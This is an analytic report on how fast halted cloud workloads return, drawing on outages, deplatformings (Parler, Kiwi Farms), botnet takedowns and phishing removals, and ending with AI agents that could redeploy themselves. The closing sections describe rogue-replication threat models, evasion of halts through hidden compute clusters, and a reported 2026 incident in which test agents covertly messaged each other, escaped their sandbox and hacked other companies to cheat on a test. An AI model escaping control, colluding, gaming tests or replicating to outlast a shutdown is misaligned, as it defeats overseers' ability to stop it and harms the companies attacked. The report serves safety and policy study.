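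The Pragmatic Engineer dates the start of the outage to 29 April. In UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024), the fund's chief executive announced on 13 May that members could log in again, see their balances and request withdrawals, so R was about 14 days for the online service. Some balances were still out of date because staff had a backlog of transactions to process, and the retirement calculators were still missing. Pension payments continued throughout. The engineers had to recover hundreds of virtual machines and their databases and applications, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*.

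Accounts differ on how much the outside backups mattered. The Pragmatic Engineer argues that UniSuper could restore its service only because it had kept backups with another company. The joint statement says only that those backups limited the loss of data and helped with the restoration. iTnews reports that Google later said backups it had made for UniSuper were also accessible. The outside copy probably made the recovery faster and more complete, but UniSuper might have recovered without it. After a deliberate halt, UniSuper could not have reached the backups at Google and would have had only the outside copy.

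UniSuper's case is an imperfect guide to a halt, because the fund rebuilt at Google with help from Google's engineers, while a halted operator would have to work alone on an unfamiliar platform. UniSuper might have had an easier alternative a year earlier. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* reports that the fund had split its workloads between Azure and two data centres of its own before moving many of them to Google over the past year. On the other hand, a chatbot's operator could reopen with whatever worked, whereas a retirement fund has to get every balance right first.

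Railway's eight-hour outage in May 2026 was much shorter, but Google had given Railway its account back within minutes, with the data still there.

Australia's financial regulator, APRA, has since sent a letter pressing banks and funds to check where they keep their backups and who can delete them, according to iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls*. APRA did not link the letter to UniSuper. Rules of this kind protect savers from accidents, but they also help a firm resume sooner after an authority deliberately halts it.

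### What companies report about leaving a provider

Survey results are much gloomier. *Cloud Cutoff Would Paralyze 97% of IT Teams, Study Finds* (Blake, 2026) describes *Sovereignty is Control, Not Location*, a study by the research firm Futurum. Futurum surveyed 1,940 technology and risk decision-makers in 28 countries in July and August 2026. Only 2.9% of the organisations could move critical workloads to another provider within 30 days of losing access to their main one. Two-thirds of respondents rated digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own systems and data, as critical, but 47% of the organisations were still planning.

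The software company Red Hat sponsored the study and sells products that make applications portable, so it gains from an alarming result. In a random sample of this size, chance would shift the 2.9% by less than one percentage point either way. Red Hat's interpretation is less sound, because the title of its own article, Lo (2026), in *Futurum Research study*, says the other 97% of teams "cannot survive" a cutoff. That group would include a company that needs 40 days to move, and UniSuper survived two weeks offline.

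*Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey by Leaseweb, a hosting company. Of the organisations surveyed, 11% could move business-critical workloads away from their largest provider within three weeks, while 55% needed more than three months or couldn't currently do it. The share in this second group ranged from 40% in Germany to 65% in the Netherlands, where the average estimate for a move was 4.7 months. Of all respondents, 78% had already taken some action to depend less on one supplier.

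These two surveys are hard to reconcile. Any company that can move in three weeks can also move in 30 days, so Futurum should have found at least as many ready companies as Leaseweb, but it found about a quarter as many. They sampled different countries, which may explain part of the gap. The situations also differed, since Blake describes companies that have lost access and Woollacott describes a migration, in which the old provider still works and engineers can copy data out of it. If this difference in situation is the main reason for the gap, the Futurum figure is the better guide to a halt.

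Akamai, which sells cloud and content delivery services, paid for a third survey, which produced a milder result. Forrester Consulting asked 528 infrastructure decision-makers at companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue about moving workloads. According to EconoTimes' *Akamai Survey Finds Half of Respondents Keep Workloads in Suboptimal Locations* (2026), 79% said relocating a production workload takes days or longer, 38% said it requires redesigning the workload, and 8% said a workload can't move at all once it is running. "Days or longer" could mean a few days or a year. The survey was largely about placing workloads closer to users, so some respondents may have been thinking of a move between two regions of one provider.

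### Why the tests and the surveys disagree

GeekyAnts reported switching to its standby in two minutes, while more than half of Leaseweb's survey respondents said leaving their provider would take over three months or be impossible. Most of the difference comes from what each counted. GeekyAnts rented the standby, copied the data and fixed the bugs before it started timing. A respondent with no second site has to count all of that work, along with choosing a supplier, negotiating a contract and retraining staff.

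The surveys also cover much more than one application. Suppose a company has 50 critical applications, and each has a 95% chance of moving within 30 days, independently of the rest. The chance that all 50 move in time is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The company could therefore truthfully answer that it can't move its critical workloads in a month, even though it could very likely move any given one. An authority usually wants to stop one workload, so the surveys probably understate how many operators could bring it back.

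They may also describe planned migrations, which can wait for budget meetings and quiet weekends. A company that has just lost its service can move faster by dropping other projects, paying more for machines and reopening without some features, as UniSuper did with its calculators.

Overconfidence biases the answers in the opposite direction. Most respondents have presumably never tried to leave, so they are guessing. IBM's *The Digital Sovereignty Index* (2026) found that 82% of respondents were confident they could prove control over their systems, but only 26% could supply the strongest standard of proof. IBM sells products for this too, and proving control is not the same as moving, but the gap is a reason to treat self-assessments with caution. GeekyAnts says, without giving data, that most organisations believe they have a warm standby but have at best backups or an unused second site.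 Companies also rarely publish accounts of failovers that were slow or lost data.

Futurum recommends that companies run timed exit tests, which would replace many of these guesses with measurements. The tests would also give each company that ran them a rehearsed way around a halt.

### How fast an authority would have to be

Putting these times into the model shows how quickly an authority would have to act against operators with different levels of preparation. The last column gives R divided by nine, the value of H that would keep the workload down 90% of the time.

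| Basis for R | R | Share of time running, H = 1 hour | Share of time running, H = 24 hours | H needed to hold the share to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third drill by GeekyAnts | 114 seconds | 97% | 99.9% | 13 seconds |
| Target in *How-to — cross-cloud disaster recovery* | 8 hours | 11% | 75% | 53 minutes |
| Recovery of UniSuper | 14 days | 0.3% | 7% | 37 hours |
| Slower half in the survey that Woollacott reports | 3 months or more | 0.05% or less | 1% or less | 10 days or more |

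For most of the companies in the surveys, an authority could take a week to find each new site and still keep the workload down more than 90% of the time. If an operator has warm standbys, any procedure that involves a telephone call is too slow, and the authority would need to halt the sites jointly or disable a dependency they share.

Few operators would stay in one row for long. GeekyAnts had a single standby, so if Azure had halted it too, the engineers would have had to build a third site from much less. Each further standby costs money even when unused, and five at 18% of the main site's cost each would add 90% to that cost. But practice shortens R. The same engineers cut it from 35 minutes to 114 seconds in three drills, and an operator that has rebuilt its service once under pressure has working files, a tested copy of its data and a list of what went wrong. An authority that halts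 a workload at one provider after another gives the operator practice each time.

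## What happened when halted customers moved elsewhere

No one was trying to stop GeekyAnts and UniSuper while they restored their services. Operators that a provider, a court or the police had deliberately halted had a harder time, but most of them came back online.

### Parler's five weeks offline

Parler was an American social network with little moderation, popular with conservatives and the far right. On Saturday 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS gave the company 24 hours' notice that it would suspend its account (Vincent, 2021, *Parler goes offline after Amazon drops AWS support*). *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* (Turton, 2021) reports that AWS complained that Parler had failed to remove content that promoted violence. The site went offline on 10 January.

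Google and Apple also removed Parler's app from their stores. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told CNBC that the three companies' statements to the press had caused most of its other suppliers to drop it. Parler therefore had to look for a new host when suppliers were reluctant to be associated with it.

The site returned in stages. On 17 January its web address worked again, but visitors found only a short message from Matze. CNN reported that Parler had registered its domain name with Epik, which also served Gab, another network used by the far right. Epik said it was not hosting the site. Three days later, Snopes' *Is Parler Being Supported by a Russian Company?* (2021) noted that Parler still lacked its earlier functions and that nobody outside the company knew who would host it.

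Parler reopened as a social network on 15 February, 36 days after the suspension. Its new host was SkySilk, a small cloud company, and the machines appeared to be in a Los Angeles building run by QuadraNet, according to DatacenterDynamics. So the return time (R) was one week for the web address and five weeks for the service. SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) reports that posts from before the suspension were missing.

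Parler had also sued AWS to get its account back but had not succeeded by then, and both app stores still banned its app. SkySilk could supply new servers but could not lift those bans, and the stores controlled how phone users installed Parler regardless of which cloud hosted it. AWS's halt lasted five weeks, and Google's and Apple's halts remained partly in place after that.

### Kiwi Farms, removed by one company after another

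The best-measured case is Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people they dislike, often by publishing private details about them. In August 2022 a member falsely reported to Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. The activist then started a campaign to make technology companies drop the forum. At least ten eventually acted against it, mostly on their own initiative and at different times.

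Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, reconstructed the sequence from company statements, the forum operators' announcements and their own copies of the site. The main events were these:

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 August | Internet carriers discard its traffic | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare stops shielding it from floods of hostile traffic | Activity falls by about 20%; the forum stays up at a Russian address |
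| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian rival of Cloudflare, drops it too | The Russian address fails |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the third company to shield it, withdraws | By 18 September every address is down, including the one on the dark web |
| 27 September | The operator restores the site | Back after about eight days |
| 23 October | Zayo, a major carrier, blocks it; others intermittently do the same | Offline for a week |
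| 30 October | The operator routes traffic through other carriers | Back, and mostly stable |
| 22 December | Carriers discard its traffic again | Activity falls by 70%, then recovers |

Kiwi Farms was completely down on only about 15 of the 120 days from Cloudflare's withdrawal to the end of the year, even though it faced what was probably the industry's most extensive effort yet against a single website. At least four of the world's roughly 15 top-tier carriers, which can reach the whole internet without paying another carrier, took part.

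The damage to the community was larger than the downtime suggests. Vu and colleagues collected every public post since 2013 (about 10.1 million from 59,200 active users), 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, posts from a rival forum and estimates of traffic to six of the forum's addresses. They compared daily activity from July to 2 September with activity from 3 September to the end of December. Posts, threads, active users and traffic all fell by about half. A random day from the later period had fewer posts than a random day from the earlier one about 95% of the time.

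Most of those who left had never been very active. Vu and colleagues defined core members as the 9% of users who had written about 80% of the posts. About 49% of the core stayed, compared with 13% of everyone else. The publicity also attracted 1,488 newcomers, whose posts scored two to two and a half times higher for toxicity during their first two weeks. Traffic to the forum's addresses doubled on the day after Cloudflare acted.

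When the forum was down, some of its activity moved to Telegram. At times in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the halts. Few members moved to the rival forum. When their own forum came back, members returned to it and the Telegram channels gradually emptied.

The halving can't all be credited to the companies. Hackers obtained members' passwords during the same period, and the operators made everyone reset them. That alone could have driven away casual users who didn't bother to log in again. Vu and colleagues also had no data on harassment away from the forum, so they couldn't tell whether its victims were any safer.

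The forum's owner could restore it because he had the software and the whole database. After three outside companies had stopped shielding the site, he built his own filter from open-source software. He also moved the forum to a hosting company that he had founded. Each refusal therefore left one fewer supplier that could halt him again. In May 2023 Harica, one of only two organisations that issue security certificates for dark-web sites, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates. It postponed the decision a day later, partly because the forum would have so few alternatives, which is also why the revocation would have been effective.

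Meanwhile, the campaign's tweets fell from nearly 900 on its busiest day to fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks, and the forum's second return didn't revive the campaign. Later attacks and blocks interrupted the forum again, though at one point it regained its earlier level of activity. By mid-2023 it ran mainly on the dark web, and an attempt to reopen on the ordinary web that July was unstable.

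The length of notice made a large difference to the outages. When the registrar DreamHost dropped the forum's domain in 2021, it gave the owner 14 days to find another registrar, and the forum had no downtime. Parler had one day's notice. An operator that gets more notice than its R can finish moving before the halt begins.

### An intelligence unit that left before the halt

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence for parts of the story and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage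 and AI services. The unit had seven weeks between the Guardian report and this announcement. Microsoft made the decision alone, and no other provider is known to have joined it.

Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings by then. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries The Guardian's follow-up report, puts the archive at up to 8,000 TB, held in the Netherlands. According to its sources, the unit moved the data out of the country in early August, within days of the original story. Moving all 8,000 TB in a week would have required an average of about 106 Gbit/s. A large cloud customer could arrange that much capacity, but it would be difficult at short notice, so the unit may have started earlier, taken longer or moved only part of the archive.

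Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to put the data on AWS. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and neither has confirmed that the data arrived. Microsoft had hosted the archive and could disable the accounts, but its final report on the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, cites press reports when it says that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competing cloud.

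Microsoft had also relied on journalists to learn of the problem. Its investigators examined the company's own invoices, documents and messages, but not the customer's files, which Microsoft promises not to open. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not see. Not opening customers' files protects their privacy, but it also lengthened the time between the first warning and the halt, and the customer could use that time to copy its files.

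What the unit lost is disputed. Military officials said it had prepared and backed up its data before Microsoft cut it off, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the decision was not harming operations. Officials had an obvious reason to make both claims even if they were false.

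A later court case suggests that the backups had gaps. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the American prosecution of a man accused of joining the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had collected 50 recordings of his calls and given six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI in a document that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The defence asked the court to stop the authentication of the six copies, and no ruling had been reported. The Shin Bet is separate from Unit 8200, so the unit may have saved its own archive while the Shin Bet's files stayed behind.

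The halt was also narrow, as Microsoft kept its wider relationship with the Israeli military and continued to help protect the country's networks. Neither side has said whether the unit went without its AI tools, or for how long. Lawfare treats the episode as a sign that private companies, as well as governments, may use "kill switches" against a state's surveillance programme. That fairly describes the withdrawal, but the evidence that the surveillance itself stopped is much weaker, since the customer had weeks to move its data elsewhere.

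### Criminal networks: TrickBot, Emotet and Lumma

Criminal operators expect halts and prepare for them. TrickBot was a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by command servers, that criminals used to install ransomware. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order against the servers, and security and telecoms companies helped it trace them in several countries.

TrickBot's operators replaced servers as Microsoft removed them. Microsoft reported that by 18 October, about a week after it announced the operation, it had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it first identified. The operators had tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft had disabled all but one, bringing the total to 120 of 128 servers, or 94%. The remaining eight were enough for TrickBot to survive, and the group went on infecting computers for more than a year. The group shut the network down itself in early 2022,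 when many of its members were already working on other malware.

Police took a different approach to Emotet, a botnet that spread through email attachments. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries, coordinated through the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, seized control of several hundred of its servers in a single operation. Infected computers then connected to machines that the police controlled. Ukrainian police arrested two suspects, and in April an update from the German police removed Emotet from infected computers.

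Emotet stayed down for nearly ten months after the police seized its network. It returned in November 2021 with help from TrickBot, a network that had survived Microsoft's operation. Researchers found TrickBot installing Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

The speed of the seizure explains only part of the difference. TrickBot's operators lost servers, which they could rent again within hours. Emotet's operators also lost the infected computers, which had taken years to collect, and had to start again. The arrests may have slowed them further.

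An operation against Lumma in May 2025 shows why the kind of asset matters. Lumma is a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals. Microsoft had found it on 394,000 Windows computers in the two months before the operation. Under a court order, Microsoft seized or blocked about 2,300 domain names that the program depended on, while the US Justice Department seized the domains that customers used to control it. Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre helped suspend infrastructure in their regions.

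American officials seized two domains of the Lumma developers' control site on 19 May. The developers announced three replacements the next day, and the officials seized those on 21 May. Trend Micro, a security company that counts how many of its customers' accounts Lumma attacks, saw the number fall after the operation and return to roughly its usual level between June and July. It also found the operators relying less on Cloudflare and more on hosts such as Selectel, a Russian company.

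The joint operation across several countries reduced Lumma's activity for about two months. The police had not arrested its main developer, and the domains were cheap to replace. Trend Micro recorded another drop in September 2025, after somebody published the personal details of people alleged to run Lumma, but activity rose again within weeks.

These measurements come from companies that sell protection against the malware, and each sees only part of its activity. They are more useful for showing when activity fell and recovered than for estimating its total size.

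Vu and colleagues point to similar results elsewhere. The FBI significantly reduced attacks on websites by acting against services that flood them with traffic for a fee, but the market for these services soon recovered. When police closed Silk Road, a drug market, and jailed its founder, buyers and sellers spread out among several smaller markets. RaidForums, a forum for stolen data, stayed closed after American officials seized it and arrested its administrator, but successors appeared. In the last two cases, the halt ended the workload for good because its operator could no longer restart it, but the demand it had served remained.

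### What ignorance adds to the halt time

None of these cases isolates the halt time (H), but a 2008 study of phishing comes closer. Phishing sites imitate a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. Criminals put up many of these sites and can open another when one comes down, so banks have to keep getting new ones removed.

Banks often hire specialist companies to take down phishing sites. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore, 2008) describes the usual steps. Banks collect reports of fake sites, add the addresses to blacklists that web browsers check, and ask whoever hosts a page to remove it. If criminals registered a domain name for the scam, banks ask the registrar to suspend it.

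The take-down companies thought they removed phishing sites within a few hours, but Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton kept measuring average lifetimes of a few days. They looked for the reason in six months of data. *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) explains that they received lists of phishing addresses from several sources, including two competing take-down companies that shared their lists with the researchers but not with each other.

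Moore and Clayton had both companies' lists of sites, while each company had only its own. Suppose company B has a contract to remove sites that imitate a certain bank, and company A finds one. A has no contract with the bank, so it does nothing, and B does not know the site exists. With both lists, the researchers could tell when either company first recorded the site and measure how long it stayed up. They could then compare sites that the responsible company knew about from the start with those it learned of late or never found.

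*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, reports that sites lasted about 5 days longer when the responsible company never learned of them. Sites that the company discovered some time after another source had listed them lasted an average of 2 days longer. If ignorance caused all of the extra time, sharing lists between companies would have removed it. In the model where a workload runs for H/(H + R) of the time, sharing would have shortened H and left R unchanged.

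Moore and Clayton estimated that the delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They called their model rough and ready, but it covered only two companies' lists, and several other companies were in the business.

Some of the 5 days may have another cause, because the comparison was not an experiment. Sites that a company failed to find might have been better hidden, or hosted by people who were slower to answer email. The researchers were puzzled that anybody removed the unnoticed sites. Their best guess was that members of the public had complained directly to internet providers.

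Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a company in the field, objected to the remedy on the blog. He argued that finding sites quickly requires heavy investment, and that companies would stop investing if they were forced to hand their discoveries to weaker rivals. Moore and Clayton had pointed to antivirus companies, which had shared samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s and were still in business. They proposed that competitors exchange raw, unchecked lists, one of several possible ways to share information.

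The delay arose even though everyone involved wanted the sites removed. Similarly, a provider that would readily refuse a customer whose workload has been halted may host the new site for days because nobody has told it. Microsoft's difficulty in following Unit 8200's data has the same cause, on a much larger scale.

### When a refusal holds

The cases differ in who acted, and also in how hard it was for the operator to replace what it lost.

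| Operator | Who acted, and how | Time until return | Hardest loss to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | AWS, with Google, Apple and other suppliers withdrawing within days | 36 days | Phone users and old posts |
| Kiwi Farms | At least ten organisations over several months | About a week, twice | Casual members |
| Unit 8200 | Microsoft alone, after seven weeks of publicity | No outage reported | Possibly some original recordings |
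| TrickBot | Microsoft and partners, removing servers as they appeared | Never completely down | Nothing essential |
| Emotet | Police in eight countries at once | Nearly ten months | The infected computers |
| Lumma | Microsoft and authorities in several countries at once | One day for the control site; about two months for activity | Nothing essential |

One provider's refusal usually delays an operator and leaves it with worse service, but it rarely stops the workload for good, because another company will host it. Parler moved to SkySilk. Kiwi Farms moved to a Russian firm, then to a host that described itself as neutral, and finally to its owner's own company. Such hosts may be small and a poor substitute for AWS, but one is enough to keep a website online.

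Halts tend to last longer when they result from joint action, although Lumma recovered faster from a joint seizure than Parler did from losing its suppliers. Parler had apparently prepared no second site, whereas criminals who rent out malware expect seizures and plan for them. Coordination alone therefore can't explain Emotet's long absence. Joint action seems to help by giving authorities a chance to take something the operator can't quickly replace. If they take only servers and addresses, the halt is likely to be short.

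Kiwi Farms survived the loss of Cloudflare because DDoS-Guard was still willing to protect it, and went completely offline only when no company would. Vu and colleagues doubt that a regulator could match even this uneven campaign by taking one company after another to court. Each decision would take months instead of hours, and the forum's owner needed only about a week to rebuild.

These six cases are also a biased sample because they are famous, and journalists are more likely to write about halted websites that return than about those that close quietly. Including small operators that gave up after losing one host would raise the apparent success rate of halts, but nobody has counted them.

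### Small workloads with human operators

Most of these workloads were easy to move. If a forum post takes about a kilobyte, the text of all 10.1 million posts on Kiwi Farms comes to about 10 GB, which a 10 Gbit/s link can transfer in about 8 seconds. Even with pictures and attachments, the whole site would fit on a few ordinary disks. Criminals can run a botnet's command servers on cheap rented machines. Unit 8200's archive was far larger, but it mainly needed storage, which any hyperscaler can supply.

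None of the operators is known to have needed thousands of scarce accelerators to reopen, so a frontier training run would probably be harder to move than these websites were. A modest model that runs on eight GPUs has hosting needs much closer to those of Kiwi Farms, and its operator could expect to find a willing host about as easily.

However, an authority might need much longer to find a relocated training run than these cases suggest, because a training run has no visitors and its operator can move it without telling anyone. Parler and Kiwi Farms needed the public to find them, so they had to announce every new address. The operators of Kiwi Farms posted 107 announcements on Telegram, mostly about when and where the forum was available, and anyone who wanted it removed could read them. A botnet's infected computers must also be able to find their command servers, which lets researchers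 trace those servers.

All of these workloads had people in charge whom an authority could pressure. Police arrested two suspected members of Emotet's group, and the founder of Silk Road was jailed. Vu and colleagues attribute much of the forum's survival to its owner's skill and persistence, and to his condemnation of crimes committed through the site, which left prosecutors little to use against him. They conclude that removing a community's suppliers is unlikely to work well unless somebody can also arrest, deter or exhaust the people who keep restoring it.

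## When an AI system directs the redeployment

People ran all the halted websites and criminal networks, so an authority could try to arrest those people or wear them down. Police can't arrest an AI system, and it doesn't get tired.

Suppose the translation company manages its three sites with an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as starting machines. AWS halts the service and the company's managers accept the decision, but the agent keeps rebuilding the service. If the company rents the agent's model from an AI developer, the developer can stop the rebuilding by refusing the agent's requests, no matter how many clouds the service has reached. The agent is much harder to stop if it runs on its own copy of the model, because it can redeploy itself along with the service.

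### What a second copy needs

To run at Google after AWS has halted it, the agent needs its model's weights there, an account, money and accelerators.

The weights are the hardest of these to replace. Copying them takes only minutes, but developers usually guard them closely, and a provider can prevent them from being copied out by cutting the network in time. These measures don't work for an open-weight model, because the agent can download the published weights again.

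At first, the agent could redeploy the workload through the company's existing accounts. The company's staff can have those closed, but they may not know about an account the agent has opened or stolen elsewhere.

Accelerators make large models expensive to run. A machine with eight A100s has 320 GB of accelerator memory, so a model with 1 TB of weights needs at least four such machines. At Azure's 2024 price of $27.20 an hour per machine, running one copy on four machines costs about $78,000 a month. A model small enough for one machine would cost about $20,000 a month. Storing the weights without running them costs perhaps a few tens of dollars a month, so a dormant copy can remain in storage for years.

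A human operator who gives in can shut down the sites that the halt missed. But if copies of an AI agent are running at five providers, nobody at the company commands them, and a copy that agrees to stop may have no way to stop the other four.

### METR's argument about rogue replication

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the best-known version of this worry in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In this scenario, a model is outside its developer's control, perhaps because somebody stole or published the weights or because the model copied them out itself. Agents running on the model earn money, for example through online fraud, and spend it on accelerators to run more agents. METR found no decisive barrier to the number of agents growing very large. To avoid a halt, the agents would spread across many hidden groups of machines, which METR calls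 stealth compute clusters. METR judged that authorities could not practically shut most of them down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites METR's post when describing emergencies in which a government might have to shut down a data centre quickly.

The argument holds only if the clusters are separate. If each has its own accounts, suppliers and payment methods, an investigator who finds one has no lead to the next. For similar reasons, criminal networks such as TrickBot are hard to eliminate.

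A small change to the earlier model of a chase shows when such a population would grow. Let T be the average time that one copy needs to pay for and start another. H is still the halt time. The number of copies then changes each day by a fraction of about

*growth* = 1/*T* − 1/*H*.

If T is 30 days and H is 60 days, the number of copies doubles roughly every six weeks, so a slow authority has more copies to find each month. If H is 10 days instead, the number halves roughly every ten days.

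### Scarce chips and the first few copies

T would not stay at 30 days as the population grew. Ten copies of the 1 TB model need 320 accelerators, which cost about $780,000 a month, while ten thousand copies need 320,000 accelerators, at about $780 million a month. The copies would then have to compete with companies such as Anthropic for capacity that relatively few providers own, and those providers would easily notice a customer that large. Supply could also become easier to control because production of advanced AI chips is concentrated in dozens of factories, as Barnett and colleagues point out.

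A shortage of chips limits the number of copies much more than it reduces the chance that some survive. A copy that needs only eight accelerators could hide among ordinary customers. The concentration of chips is reassuring if a few dozen copies could do little harm, but much less so if the authority needs to stop every copy.

A better reason for optimism is that the population can die out by chance while it is still small. If copies start and stop at random at the average rates above, a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out with probability T/H, provided H is longer than T. With T at 30 days and H at 60, that is 50%. If five independent copies are already running, the chance that all five lines die out is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Cutting H to 40 days raises the chances to 75% for one copy and 24% for five.

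*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls this early period the self-exfiltration window. A highly capable system has just begun to operate independently, but has no backup sites and still depends on machines and networks that authorities can identify. The window may last longer than the figure for five copies suggests, because copies of one model will probably tend to choose similar providers and similar ways of hiding. An investigator who finds one may know where to look for the others.

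An authority could still easily act too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players responded to an obvious warning by unplugging AI servers internationally. This took a few months, and by then a copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers. The outcome of a game depends on its designers' assumptions, so it is poor evidence of how well a real copy could hide. A delay of months is easier to believe, because an international shutdown would need the cooperation of many governments and site owners.

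### What tests show about copying and renting machines

The UK's AI Security Institute published the first large set of tests for these abilities, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting money and computing power, copying out model weights, starting a copy on new machines and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 groups. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

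Scores then rose quickly. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success on its replication tests at 60%, up from 5% for models in 2023. The tests are simplified tasks in controlled settings, and to copy itself in practice, an agent has to complete a chain of them. An agent that succeeds at each of four steps 60% of the time completes all four 13% of the time. It can retry after a failure, though, unless the failure has alerted somebody.

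More recent evidence concerns the computers of the company that built the AI system, where the system would not have to rent anything. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies use them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without any human knowing. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

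An AI agent could start extra copies without any wish to escape, because more computing is useful for almost any task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that models are rewarded in training for convincing their graders that they have solved a problem, by whatever means work. METR's agents often tried to cheat on the hardest tasks.

METR's conclusion is reassuring about a company that has started to investigate, but it is less informative about how soon a company would start. An incident at OpenAI two months later provided some evidence on that.

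### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in these tests got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

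At OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

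OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent exchanging messages and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline and rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
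| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer runs at Modal, a cloud company |
| 11–13 July | Agents act on Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
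| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find another version of the model still in use and shut it down |

#### Where the models ran

The agents acted on computers at several companies, but the models directing them ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI had started the runs, and neither its account nor the outside investigation describes a copy of the weights running anywhere else. The models' text was turned into commands, which ran first in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer at OpenAI, and later also on other companies' machines. Programs that the agents left on those machines still needed a model for further instructions.

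Stopping the model therefore ends new actions everywhere, including at sites that nobody has found yet. For example, the attack wound down when many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Some agents continued into 13 July, and Hugging Face's own defences may also have contributed. OpenAI did not receive the alert that led it to act until six days later, so nobody there had deliberately halted the attack.

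Each site has to be cleaned up separately. On 20 July alone, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used for messages, and started to rebuild a whole cluster. Hugging Face had already replaced some of its stolen credentials. But even if Hugging Face had cleaned its own systems perfectly, the agents could have kept using the application at Modal and an account they had taken over at another company for as long as the tests continued.

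Clean-up still matters after the model has stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Another AI system or a person could use any similar means of access that remains after a halt.

Clean-up also cannot remove what a model has learned. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, it unknowingly cut off the agents' messages and their route to the internet. Agents had found another route by just after midnight on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed, and they set up a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI notes that the research model had gone through training while the old message board and internet route existed. Erasing the messages did not remove habits that training had already built into the weights.

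This is the closest the incident comes to a measured return time (R), but it differs from a redeployment at another provider because OpenAI itself restarted the agents. If a copy of the weights had been running at a second provider, the agents there would have continued even after OpenAI ended every test. OpenAI would have had to find that copy before it could stop them.

#### How long the halt took

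Eleven days passed between the agents' first intrusion at Modal and OpenAI's discovery of its connection to Hugging Face. If an authority took 11 days to halt an AI system each time, and the system could restart elsewhere 2 hours after each halt, it would be running more than 99% of the time.

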